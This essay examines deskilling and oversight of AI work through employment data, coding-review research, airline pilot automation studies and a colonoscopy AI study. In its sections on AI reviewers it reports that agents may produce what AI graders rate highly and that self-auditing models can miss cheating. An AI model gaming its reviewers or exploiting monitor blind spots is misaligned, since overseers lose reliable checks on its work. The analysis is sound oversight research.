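In October 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* reported that the declines among the youngest workers in exposed jobs had deepened, with weaker signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34. Over the previous year, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 5.4% for young women and 3.1% for young men. But employment for young women also fell by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, so most of their recent decline is not specific to exposed work.

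Other data show a fall in hiring too. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used US administrative records that link workers to employers. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, hires of people aged 22 to 24 fell soon after ChatGPT's release and stayed down. Their employment fell by 12% over ten quarters, mainly because fewer were hired. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that hiring of young people on permanent contracts in France had fallen more in exposed occupations. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

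### The dispute over the cause

It is much less clear that AI caused the fall. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the new results, describes them as patterns, not as estimates of AI's effect.

Education poses the most serious difficulty. In the sample that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to 9 points and is only weakly significant. The data fit either of two explanations. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. Or AI may be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case it would do the most damage to graduate jobs, and controlling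 for education would remove part of the effect being measured.

Timing is another problem, because exposed occupations had been declining relative to other jobs since mid-2020. They had boomed early in the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. But by November 2022 they were back at about their 2018–2019 relative position, and they then fell about 17 points further. The end of a boom does not easily explain a decline that continued for more than three years after they had returned to their earlier position.

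Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing can discourage hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet are among those who have raised this explanation, in *Looking for the Ladder*, written for the think tank Economic Innovation Group. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the 18-point gap barely changed. Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. Tucker estimates that monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment, but found no evidence that it explains the rapid drop in hires.

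Remote work may also contribute, since juniors are harder to train at a distance. Controlling for remote work reduces the gap in the payroll data from 18 to 15 points. Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job postings, found that it explains considerably more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI exposure, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in the data.

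The payroll sample may also overstate the national gap between the most and least exposed fifths. Between 2022 and 2024 that gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, they show almost the same gap, 23 and 21 points. The evidence of a decline is therefore stronger for the office work that agents are taking over than for young workers in general.

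In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates from June to August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market, compared with earlier summers. Unemployment did not rise significantly even when they included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.

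Low unemployment is good news for graduates, but fewer of them may still be getting the junior work that teaches oversight. Someone who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in an occupation less exposed to AI counts as employed, yet will not learn to find a refund bug. This is true whether AI, interest rates or remote work kept them out of programming. The cause matters more for whether the jobs return. Lower interest rates could bring back jobs that high rates suppressed, but would do less for jobs that disappeared because agents do the work at lower cost.

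## The view that overseers no longer need hands-on skill

On a third view, overseers don't need experience writing code by hand. They say what a system should do and judge whether it does it, while tests, proof checkers and other AIs look for errors inside it. If this is right, a shortage of people with that experience would do little harm, and it would hardly matter how much coding skill engineers keep by supervising.

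Some teams already work partly this way. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners. One said that reviewing an AI's implementation by hand took three to four times as long as generating it, which creates a strong incentive to move checks elsewhere. Another wanted a linter, a program that scans code for forbidden patterns, to enforce every rule that matters. That engineer expected people to be able to work out what a system was doing when they had to, using logs and diagrams, but not to understand each line.

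The scale of AI output also supports this view. Anthropic has raised the possibility that models will produce millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse. Even an engineer who wrote Go every day couldn't read all of it, so keeping people in practice would not be enough to oversee it.

### Compilers

Early programmers wrote assembly language, which spells out a program one processor instruction at a time. Today a compiler translates languages such as Go into those instructions. Most programmers never look at the compiler's output and could not read it fluently, yet they build working payment systems. If plain English is becoming the next programming language, reading Go may become as specialized as reading assembly is now.

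Programmers can ignore the compiler's output because they can nearly always trust it, though compilers do have bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs for three years and found more than 325 unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. But a language definition specifies what each valid program should do, so anyone can show that the compiler got it wrong, and one repair fixes the problem for everybody. Some people, including compiler writers, still read assembly.

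"Let customers get refunds" has no such definition. The agent has to decide whether a refund restores a used discount code, and it may decide differently next time. One of the practitioners told Stolze and Strässle that models work from a weak specification that an experienced engineer would challenge. The newest models still have this problem. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed OpenAI's latest model in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and judged it brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for its employees.

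Agents will probably become more reliable, and a good one can ask about the discount code. A second difference would remain, because Go source fully determines what a program does, while a request leaves most of the behavior open. Someone who cannot read Go has only the request, and so knows less about the program than a Go programmer who cannot read assembly. One interviewee could no longer change parts of a system because he could not trace why they were built that way.

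How much overseers need hands-on skill depends on the work. They already don't need it for a short-lived prototype, whose code another interviewee was happy for nobody to understand. But the same interviewee wanted people to understand precisely what every statement in a database migration does.

### Calculators and relearning

Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses as evidence that calculators did not ruin students' arithmetic, which schools had worried about for decades. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies and Ellington (2003) combined 54, and both found that calculator use tended to improve students' skills.

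Hembree and Dessart found gains in pencil-and-paper skill when students used calculators alongside traditional instruction, so the students were still learning to calculate by hand. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills. In Ellington's analysis, skills improved when students could use calculators in tests as well as in class. When tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, though calculator use did not hinder students' skills. The studies therefore suggest that a tool does little harm to people who also practice without it, but they provide less evidence about engineers who stop writing code altogether.

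A calculator also does a smaller part of the job than an AI agent does. A student working out a 15% discount must still decide what to multiply, and each sum has one right answer. An agent that writes the refund code chooses the method too. Margondai and colleagues note that earlier tools took over storage and calculation, whereas generative AI takes over composition. They treat the idea that this makes AI more harmful as a hypothesis with limited support. The evidence on other tools is mixed. In 57 pooled studies, older adults who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, perhaps partly because healthier people use more of it. But habitual use of satellite navigation predicted a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years.

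Even if engineers lose the skill, they might relearn it when they need it. The skill equation from Catalini and colleagues suggests this would be slow. Suppose skill fades at 20% a year, and an engineer who has dropped to 20% of their old level goes back to writing code for 10 hours a week. They would need ln 4 / 0.2, or about 7 years, to get back to 80%. But a complete beginner would need about 8 years to reach the same level, so the equation gives former experts almost no head start. That is hard to believe, because Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in 1885 that relearning forgotten material takes less time than learning it the first time.

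Relearning is therefore a good reply to worries about deskilling when the work can wait. It doesn't help a graduate who never had the skill, or an engineer who has to rescue a half-finished migration tonight. People also have to notice that they need the skill, and they won't learn that from a refund bug nobody detects.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Machine-checked proof is the most favorable case for the third view. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes the claim in a formal language with an exact meaning, and a person or an AI then writes a proof in the same language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, no matter who wrote it or how long it is. People still have to trust the kernel and the axioms, and to confirm that the formal claim matches what they meant, but they do not have to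 follow the proof.

The same method works for programs. For a charge c and refunds r₁ to rₙ, the engineer could require the billing code to satisfy this:

if r₁ + … + rₙ ≤ c, then balance = c − (r₁ + … + rₙ)

Code that ignores refunds cannot meet this requirement. The proof covers every set of amounts, not just the one a test would check, so the engineer no longer needs to know where Go code tends to break.

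They do need to notice what the requirement leaves out. It doesn't rule out refunds that add up to more than the charge, so code with a valid proof could still pay a customer too much. A badly written requirement can even fail to constrain refunds at all. If one definition makes every refund positive and another makes every refund negative, no refund satisfies both. The requirement then applies only to charges without refunds, and the code that ignores refunds passes.

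A proof checker therefore does most of the work of detecting and diagnosing errors, but it makes specifying the requirements more important. The overseer needs to understand billing and read formal statements, but doesn't need to write proofs. It is unclear whether people can learn to spot an empty requirement without having written many requirements themselves.

Mathematics suits this arrangement because a one-page claim can have a proof hundreds of pages long. But few firms have a formal statement of everything their billing service should do, and nobody knows how to formally specify that code will be easy to change in five years. One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees said that automatic checks often could not assess maintainability or architectural trade-offs. Ordinary tests take less work to write than proofs, but they are weaker, especially if the agent writes them. An agent that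 misunderstands the request can build the same mistake into both the code and the tests, so the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

### How far AI can take over judgment

If AI could also judge what nobody has formalized, people would have much less left to do. Research plans are a demanding test because no checker can verify that a plan is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field had scored the proposals, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 proposal pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

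The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 barely beat chance, and the other models did not. On the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

The human lead is less impressive than it looks. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one proposal seemed clearly better. Before discussion, and with no filter for confidence, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed.

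An October result points the other way. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. They only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried the experiments out. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The best models' efficiency with computing time had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

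The two results are compatible. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results, so a model could try something, see the score and adjust, whereas a model reading a safety proposal gets no score. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

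*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with the papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities, more because their concrete approaches differed from people's than because they missed the directions people were pursuing. This result does not fit the pattern of models being good at methods and bad at choosing goals. However, the measure would also give a lower score to a proposal that was better than anything people tried.

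Letting a model think for longer does not reliably help. Fable 5's score on TASTE rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, but *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests choices at decision points in long tasks, found that a larger reasoning budget made no difference. This is probably because the evidence that would settle the choice appears only later in the task. Skill at execution also only partly predicted how well models made these choices. Across 11 models, scores on a well-known coding benchmark accounted for 39% of the variation.

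AI is taking over judgment fastest where results come back quickly. An agent can learn within minutes that a refund test fails, but flaws in a billing system's design may take years to show. Human overseers also get slow feedback on design, so their judgment of it may be worse than they think.

### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

AI code review worked surprisingly well even with models that are now very old. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) trained models to criticize code and found that they caught more bugs than contractors paid to review it. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. A firm that wants to find the most errors per dollar therefore has good reason to use AI reviewers.

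The main objection is that an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code, or as the other AI reviewers. Suppose each AI reviewer misses a share m of faulty changes, and the correlation between their misses is r. The share that gets past two of them is

m² + r · m(1 − m)

Suppose the first AI reviewer misses 20%. The table shows how much a second reviewer helps.

| Second reviewer | Faulty changes that get past both |
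|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| An AI that misses 20%, with independent misses | 4% |
| An AI that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.5 | 12% |
| An engineer who misses 40%, with independent misses | 8% |

The engineer misses twice as many faults as the second AI but adds more protection, provided the engineer and the first AI miss different faults. An engineer who missed 60% of faults would do as well as the second AI, because the second AI tends to miss the same faults as the first. A person can therefore be worth keeping as a reviewer long after AI has become better at reviewing.

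Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so using a reviewer model from another company only partly solves the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

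TASTE contains an example of such a shared bias. The researchers' instructions were not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Models received the same instructions but often focused on this anyway, and a majority vote among them would not have corrected the bias. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on the 18 affected pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

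An agent may also learn what its reviewer approves of. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If so, the agent's errors would fall in the reviewer's blind spots more often than by chance.

One reply is that people share blind spots too. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently and ran a million tests on each version. Several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. A human reviewer can also lose independence by reading the agent's favorable summary before opening the code, and may then look only where the agent looked.

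A better reply is to use checks that differ in method and so do not share a language model's habits, such as a proof checker or a test that charges a customer, refunds the money and looks at the balance. These work for errors that somebody has thought to specify. For the rest, a firm has to find out how often its AI reviewers miss the same errors, and it cannot learn this from their reports. Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditor running on Opus 5.5 to look for cheating in every run, including those of Opus 5.5 itself. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the leading models. People confirmed each case that it flagged, which removes false alarms but does not reveal cheating that it missed. To find errors that every AI reviewer missed, a firm needs other evidence, such as a customer's complaint or a review by an engineer who can still read the code.

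## Airline pilots: which skills survive when the autopilot flies

Airline pilots have supervised machines for longer than almost any other group of experts. On most flights, an autopilot moves the controls, an autothrottle sets the engine power, and a flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each turn. The pilots program the route, watch the instruments and take over when something goes wrong. They learned to fly without most of these systems, so their record is much more relevant to deskilling than to never-skilling.

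A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer suggested that flying skills fade unevenly. They trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The ability to read the instruments and move the controls mostly survived, but memory for procedures and other mental skills got much worse. Airline pilots, by contrast, keep working but watch the autopilot fly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what pilots can still do after years of this.

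### The Boeing 747 experiment

Casner and colleagues recruited 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who worked for US airlines and had nearly 18,000 flight hours on average. The pilots flew a simulator around Memphis, an airport most had never flown to. A copilot working for the researchers carried out their orders but gave no advice.

In the first part, pilots flew with three levels of automation. With full automation, the autopilot flew the plane. At the middle level, the pilots flew by hand but followed the flight director, a display that shows which control inputs to make. At the lowest level, they flew by hand using only the basic instruments. All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying this way, but only two still practiced it at least sometimes.

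The table shows how often pilots made a significant error, which meant straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or far enough off course to go past the end of the deviation scale. Pilots used the autopilot only during the arrival.

| Phase and error | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
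| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: left or right of path | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: above or below path | – | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | – | 0% | 0% |
| Missed approach: course | – | 6% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed | – | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: altitude | – | 0% | 6% |

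During arrival and approach, errors were not significantly related to the level of automation or to how much pilots had practiced recently. The few pilots who left the approach path noticed quickly and broke off the landing. They struggled more in the missed approach, when a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away, and a lot happens at once. There they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds on basic instruments, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director. (The paper's text swaps the two conditions.)

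Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. That conclusion is reasonable for routine flying, but a study of 16 pilots is too small to rule out a moderate loss. For example, speed errors on arrival were almost three times as common with the flight director as with the autopilot, yet the difference was not statistically significant.

The second part took away the flight management computer and its map. Pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do and none still practiced. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, all but one reached it, and nobody strayed from an assigned speed. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight:

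| Navigation task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

The altitude errors averaged nearly 4,700 feet. They came from four pilots who had read the new altitude off the chart and said it aloud but never descended. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the whole exercise without any of these errors.

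For the third part, Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. They made the pilot's altimeter lag, skewed the pilot's heading indicator, and blocked the sensors that feed every airspeed display.

| Pilots who… | Altimeter | Heading | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
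| diagnosed the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 75% | 38% | 94% |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but many did not investigate it. The cockpit still had working altimeters, but five pilots did not look at them, and all five left their assigned altitude. The airspeed fault was harder because no display was correct. Half the pilots sorted it out after at most two stall warnings, while the others needed between four and 13. At the first stall warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added power. The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practiced handling puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest on any of the three faults.

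### Why these skills matter for oversight

The skills that declined most resemble the parts of oversight described earlier. Tracking the aircraft's position is monitoring, and working out which altimeter is wrong is diagnosis. A pilot who doesn't know what should happen next can't tell whether the computer is doing it. A pilot can hold a steady altitude and still fail at all of this. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". The engineer who reviews refund code needs a similar picture of where the money should be at each step.

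The pilots failed at a later stage than the programmers in the Python experiment, where most of those who failed had never run a relevant check. The pilots almost always knew that something was wrong, probably because a faulty altimeter soon gives readings that visibly conflict with other instruments, while a refund bug stays hidden.

The experiment does not directly show that the pilots had lost skill, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that still navigated by beacon. A blocked airspeed system might have confused pilots just as badly before cockpits were automated. The navigation errors are harder to explain this way, because all 16 pilots had once learned and practiced the procedures involved. The pattern also matches the 1971 experiment, which did test people before and after a break. Skill loss is therefore the most likely explanation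 for much of the navigation trouble, but its size is unknown.

Casner and colleagues also looked at whether attentive pilots did better. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). Mind-wandering was not significantly related to errors in controlling the aircraft.

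Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep their own navigation skills. If so, ρ, the learning rate of supervising, depends heavily on how attentively people supervise, and people who spend the day checking an agent's work could keep their skills by following it closely.

But the correlations could have other explanations. The experimenters recorded pilots' thoughts during one day in a simulator, which may not reflect their habits over a career. A pilot who was distracted that day could miss a turn without having lost any skill. Some people may also be better at both concentrating and navigating. With 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.83, so the link could be very weak or very strong. To show that attention preserves skill, researchers would need to have some pilots monitor more actively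 for months and then compare them with others. Casner and colleagues called for more research on active monitoring, but doubted that people can keep their minds on a machine that seldom fails.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Other studies compare pilots by how much they have flown recently. These studies mostly measure precision at the controls, so they are more about execution than oversight.

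Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 pilots from one airline in a Boeing 737 simulator. They had to fly an approach with one engine out, a crosswind and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, and then abandon the landing. In the previous month, each pilot had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand, averaging three.

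Pilots who had recently flown more of these approaches held their airspeed more steadily. After adjusting for total flight hours, the correlation between recent approaches and airspeed variation was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences in airspeed control. Total flight hours were not significantly related to any measure of performance. Pilots with more years on older, less automated aircraft moved the controls somewhat more smoothly but did not fly a more accurate path. Ebbatson found a link with recent practice in 12 of more than 70 measures, compared with about four expected by chance. In all 12, more practice went with smaller errors or gentler control movements.

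One weakness is that pilots partly choose how often to switch off the autopilot. Those who fly well by hand may do it more because they enjoy it or feel safe doing it, in which case skill would cause the practice.

Pilots have less say in how much they practice when the airline's schedule determines how often they land. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) compared 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline. The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and had each made 16 or 17 landings in the past 30 days, while the long-haul pilots flew the larger A340 and had made two to four. All flew a ten-minute simulated approach to Munich by hand, without a flight director, in gusty wind and low cloud.

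Recent practice predicted precision better than total flight hours or time since flight school. The sample was well suited to separating these factors because the short-haul captains had left flight school about 18 years earlier, and the long-haul first officers about 12. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a further analysis of the same pilots, reports average errors for the demanding stretch between 1,000 and 270 feet. Long-haul pilots strayed about twice as far from the approach path as short-haul pilots, both sideways and vertically.

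The aircraft type could account for some of this. The A340 is more than four times as heavy and approaches the runway faster. Airbus designed the two types to handle alike, but Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar accept that pilots may not be able to fly them identically by hand. Ebbatson's pilots all flew the same simulator, so differences between aircraft cannot explain that result. Recent practice probably matters, since the two studies have similar results despite their different weaknesses.

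An earlier study, probably drawn largely from the same pilots, compared two extreme groups. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. Seven of the captains went outside the limits that pilots must meet to keep their license, compared with two of the first officers. Group membership correlated with average error at more than 0.7. But the captains were also 20 years older on average, and comparing only the extremes makes a correlation look stronger than it would be among all pilots.

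These results conflict less with Casner's than they seem to, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, while Haslbeck and colleagues measured small deviations and used a stricter limit. A pilot can therefore become noticeably less precise without making an error that Casner would count. The long-haul captains had about 15,000 flight hours, many of them spent monitoring the autopilot in cruise, and those hours did not keep their landings precise. ρ seems to be low for precision at the controls.

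Pilots may know that automation has weakened their manual skills without realizing how much. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% thought flying automated aircraft had this effect. But when Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic maneuvers without automation, they performed below the standard for an airline license while rating their own skill highly.

Newer evidence is mostly indirect. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* describes a 2025 survey and field observations suggesting that skills are slipping even among experienced instructors. It attributes this partly to restrictive airline policies and pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag them for flying by hand. This helps explain why pilots don't practice, but it does not measure their skill.

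### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues call two crashes prominent signs of weak manual flying. The official investigations partly support this, but they also describe problems with training, equipment and teamwork.

In June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, the crew never recognized the stall, and all 228 people on board died. The French investigation bureau BEA found in 2012 that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. Strictly speaking, this is never-skilling rather than deskilling, because the pilots had not been taught these skills in the first place. The BEA also pointed to the breakdown in teamwork after the initial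 surprise, the lack of a clear display showing that the airspeed readings disagreed, and flight director commands that may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco in clear weather in July 2013. While trying to lose height, the pilot changed the automation settings, which stopped the autothrottle from controlling speed. The crew noticed too late that the aircraft was slowing, and it hit a seawall short of the runway, killing three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed, and thought that more practice at flying the 777 by hand would probably have helped. It also cited the autothrottle's complexity, shortcomings in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, and fatigue.

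In both cases the pilots did not understand what the aircraft was doing and also controlled it poorly. Better hand-flying might have saved either flight, but so might a clearer display.

A larger collection of cases is ambiguous in the same way. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) identified 73 accidents and incidents between 2010 and 2024 in which airliners went out of control in flight. In 41 of them, reports cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. Late recognition is a failure of monitoring, so we can't attribute all 41 cases to poor hand-flying. The collection also leaves out most successful rescues. In 2008, for example, a computer fault pushed the nose of a Qantas A330 sharply down during cruise. According to Ebbatson, the crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand, and investigators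 praised their handling.

### Fewer accidents with less practice

Flying has become safer as automation has spread. Leonidov argues for more manual practice but accepts that automation has generally improved safety. That improvement is a strong objection to the view that fading skills make automation a bad idea.

A low accident rate is weaker evidence that pilots have kept their skills than that flying is safe, because more reliable automation can offset a decline in pilots' ability to handle emergencies. Suppose pilots once had to take over in an emergency on 100 flights in every million and failed 1% of the time, causing one accident. If better automation cuts the number of emergencies to 10 and lack of practice raises the failure rate to 3%, there will be 0.3 accidents per million flights. Passengers are safer overall, even though each emergency is three times as likely to end in an accident.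 In this example, automation would make flying more dangerous only if pilots failed in more than 10% of emergencies.

These numbers are invented, and better engines, terrain warnings and crew training also contributed to the real improvement. But the example shows why an industry's safety record isn't enough to judge whether its overseers are losing skill. A growing share of the remaining accidents may also come from the situations people handle worst. Leonidov cites industry figures for 2012 to 2016 in which loss of control accounted for about 3% of recorded events but nearly a third of fatal accidents.

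An employer could reasonably accept some deskilling if the machine became reliable enough to need human help far less often than before. A coding agent whose work regularly needs correction is not yet that reliable.

### From autopilots to AI agents

The pilots in these studies had mastered flying before they began relying on autopilot. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future pilots get less initial training in hand-flying and reading instruments. The finding that some skills last may therefore not apply to a graduate who has always used an AI agent.

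Airlines also test their pilots regularly, which helps keep their skills above a minimum standard. The pilots in Ebbatson's study had all just passed a routine proficiency check. Even so, an examiner rated 22% of them as tolerable but weak at flying by hand, so passing a check does not mean that a skill is strong. Engineers usually face no such test after they are hired, so their skills could decline further before anyone noticed.

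The pilots best retained their hand-eye skills, which programming hardly uses. The closest equivalent, typing correct syntax from memory, matters little for review. Engineers mainly need to keep track of what a program is doing and work out why it went wrong, which is closer to the navigation and fault-finding that the pilots in Casner's study had trouble with.

Other differences favor engineers. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, pilots may wait hours for something to happen and then have to act fast, which code reviewers seldom have to do. Agents also make mistakes more often than autopilots do, so an attentive reviewer gets more practice at finding them.

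An autopilot is easier to supervise than an AI agent in one respect, though. It follows a route the pilots entered themselves, and they can compare its position with a published chart. An engineer reviewing an agent's refund code often has no such reference, and has to work out the right answer before judging whether the agent has found it.

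## Endoscopy and radiology: what happens when the AI is switched off

Doctors have used AI for much less time than pilots have used autopilots, but medicine allows a more direct test because a clinic can switch the software off and count what its doctors find without it.

Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and, while withdrawing it, looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the same video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor still steers the camera and judges each box, so using this software is much closer to doing the work oneself than reviewing an agent's code is. If doctors' skills fade even under these conditions, engineers who hand over whole tasks have more reason to worry about theirs.

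### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centers that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software then turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors sometimes worked with it and sometimes without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. It excluded each center's first 100 examinations after installation to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

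Before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterward, when they worked without it, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall matters because patients whose doctors have higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

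The size of the fall varied widely between centers. The later figures in this table are calculated from the totals Budzyń and colleagues give for each center.

| Center | Before AI | After AI, software off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
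| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concluded that the best detectors had declined the most. Budzyń and colleagues mention another possible explanation, regression to the mean, in which a center with an unusually high detection rate in one period will probably have a lower rate in the next, whatever it changes. That could explain why Center 3 fell furthest, but it doesn't easily explain why all four centers fell. At the other three centers, the detection rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, with a 95% interval running from a fall of about 9.5 points to a rise of about half a point. Dropping the worst-affected center is a harsh test, but it shows how much the result depends on fewer than 400 examinations at that center.

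### Objections to the study

In a commentary in the same journal, Ahmad called the result the first real-world clinical evidence consistent with deskilling by AI. Margondai and colleagues list objections from Ahmad and others, starting with differences between the two groups of patients. The later group included more men (45% compared with 38%), who tend to have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. Adjusting for sex, age and alarm symptoms only moved the odds ratio from 0.70 to 0.69.

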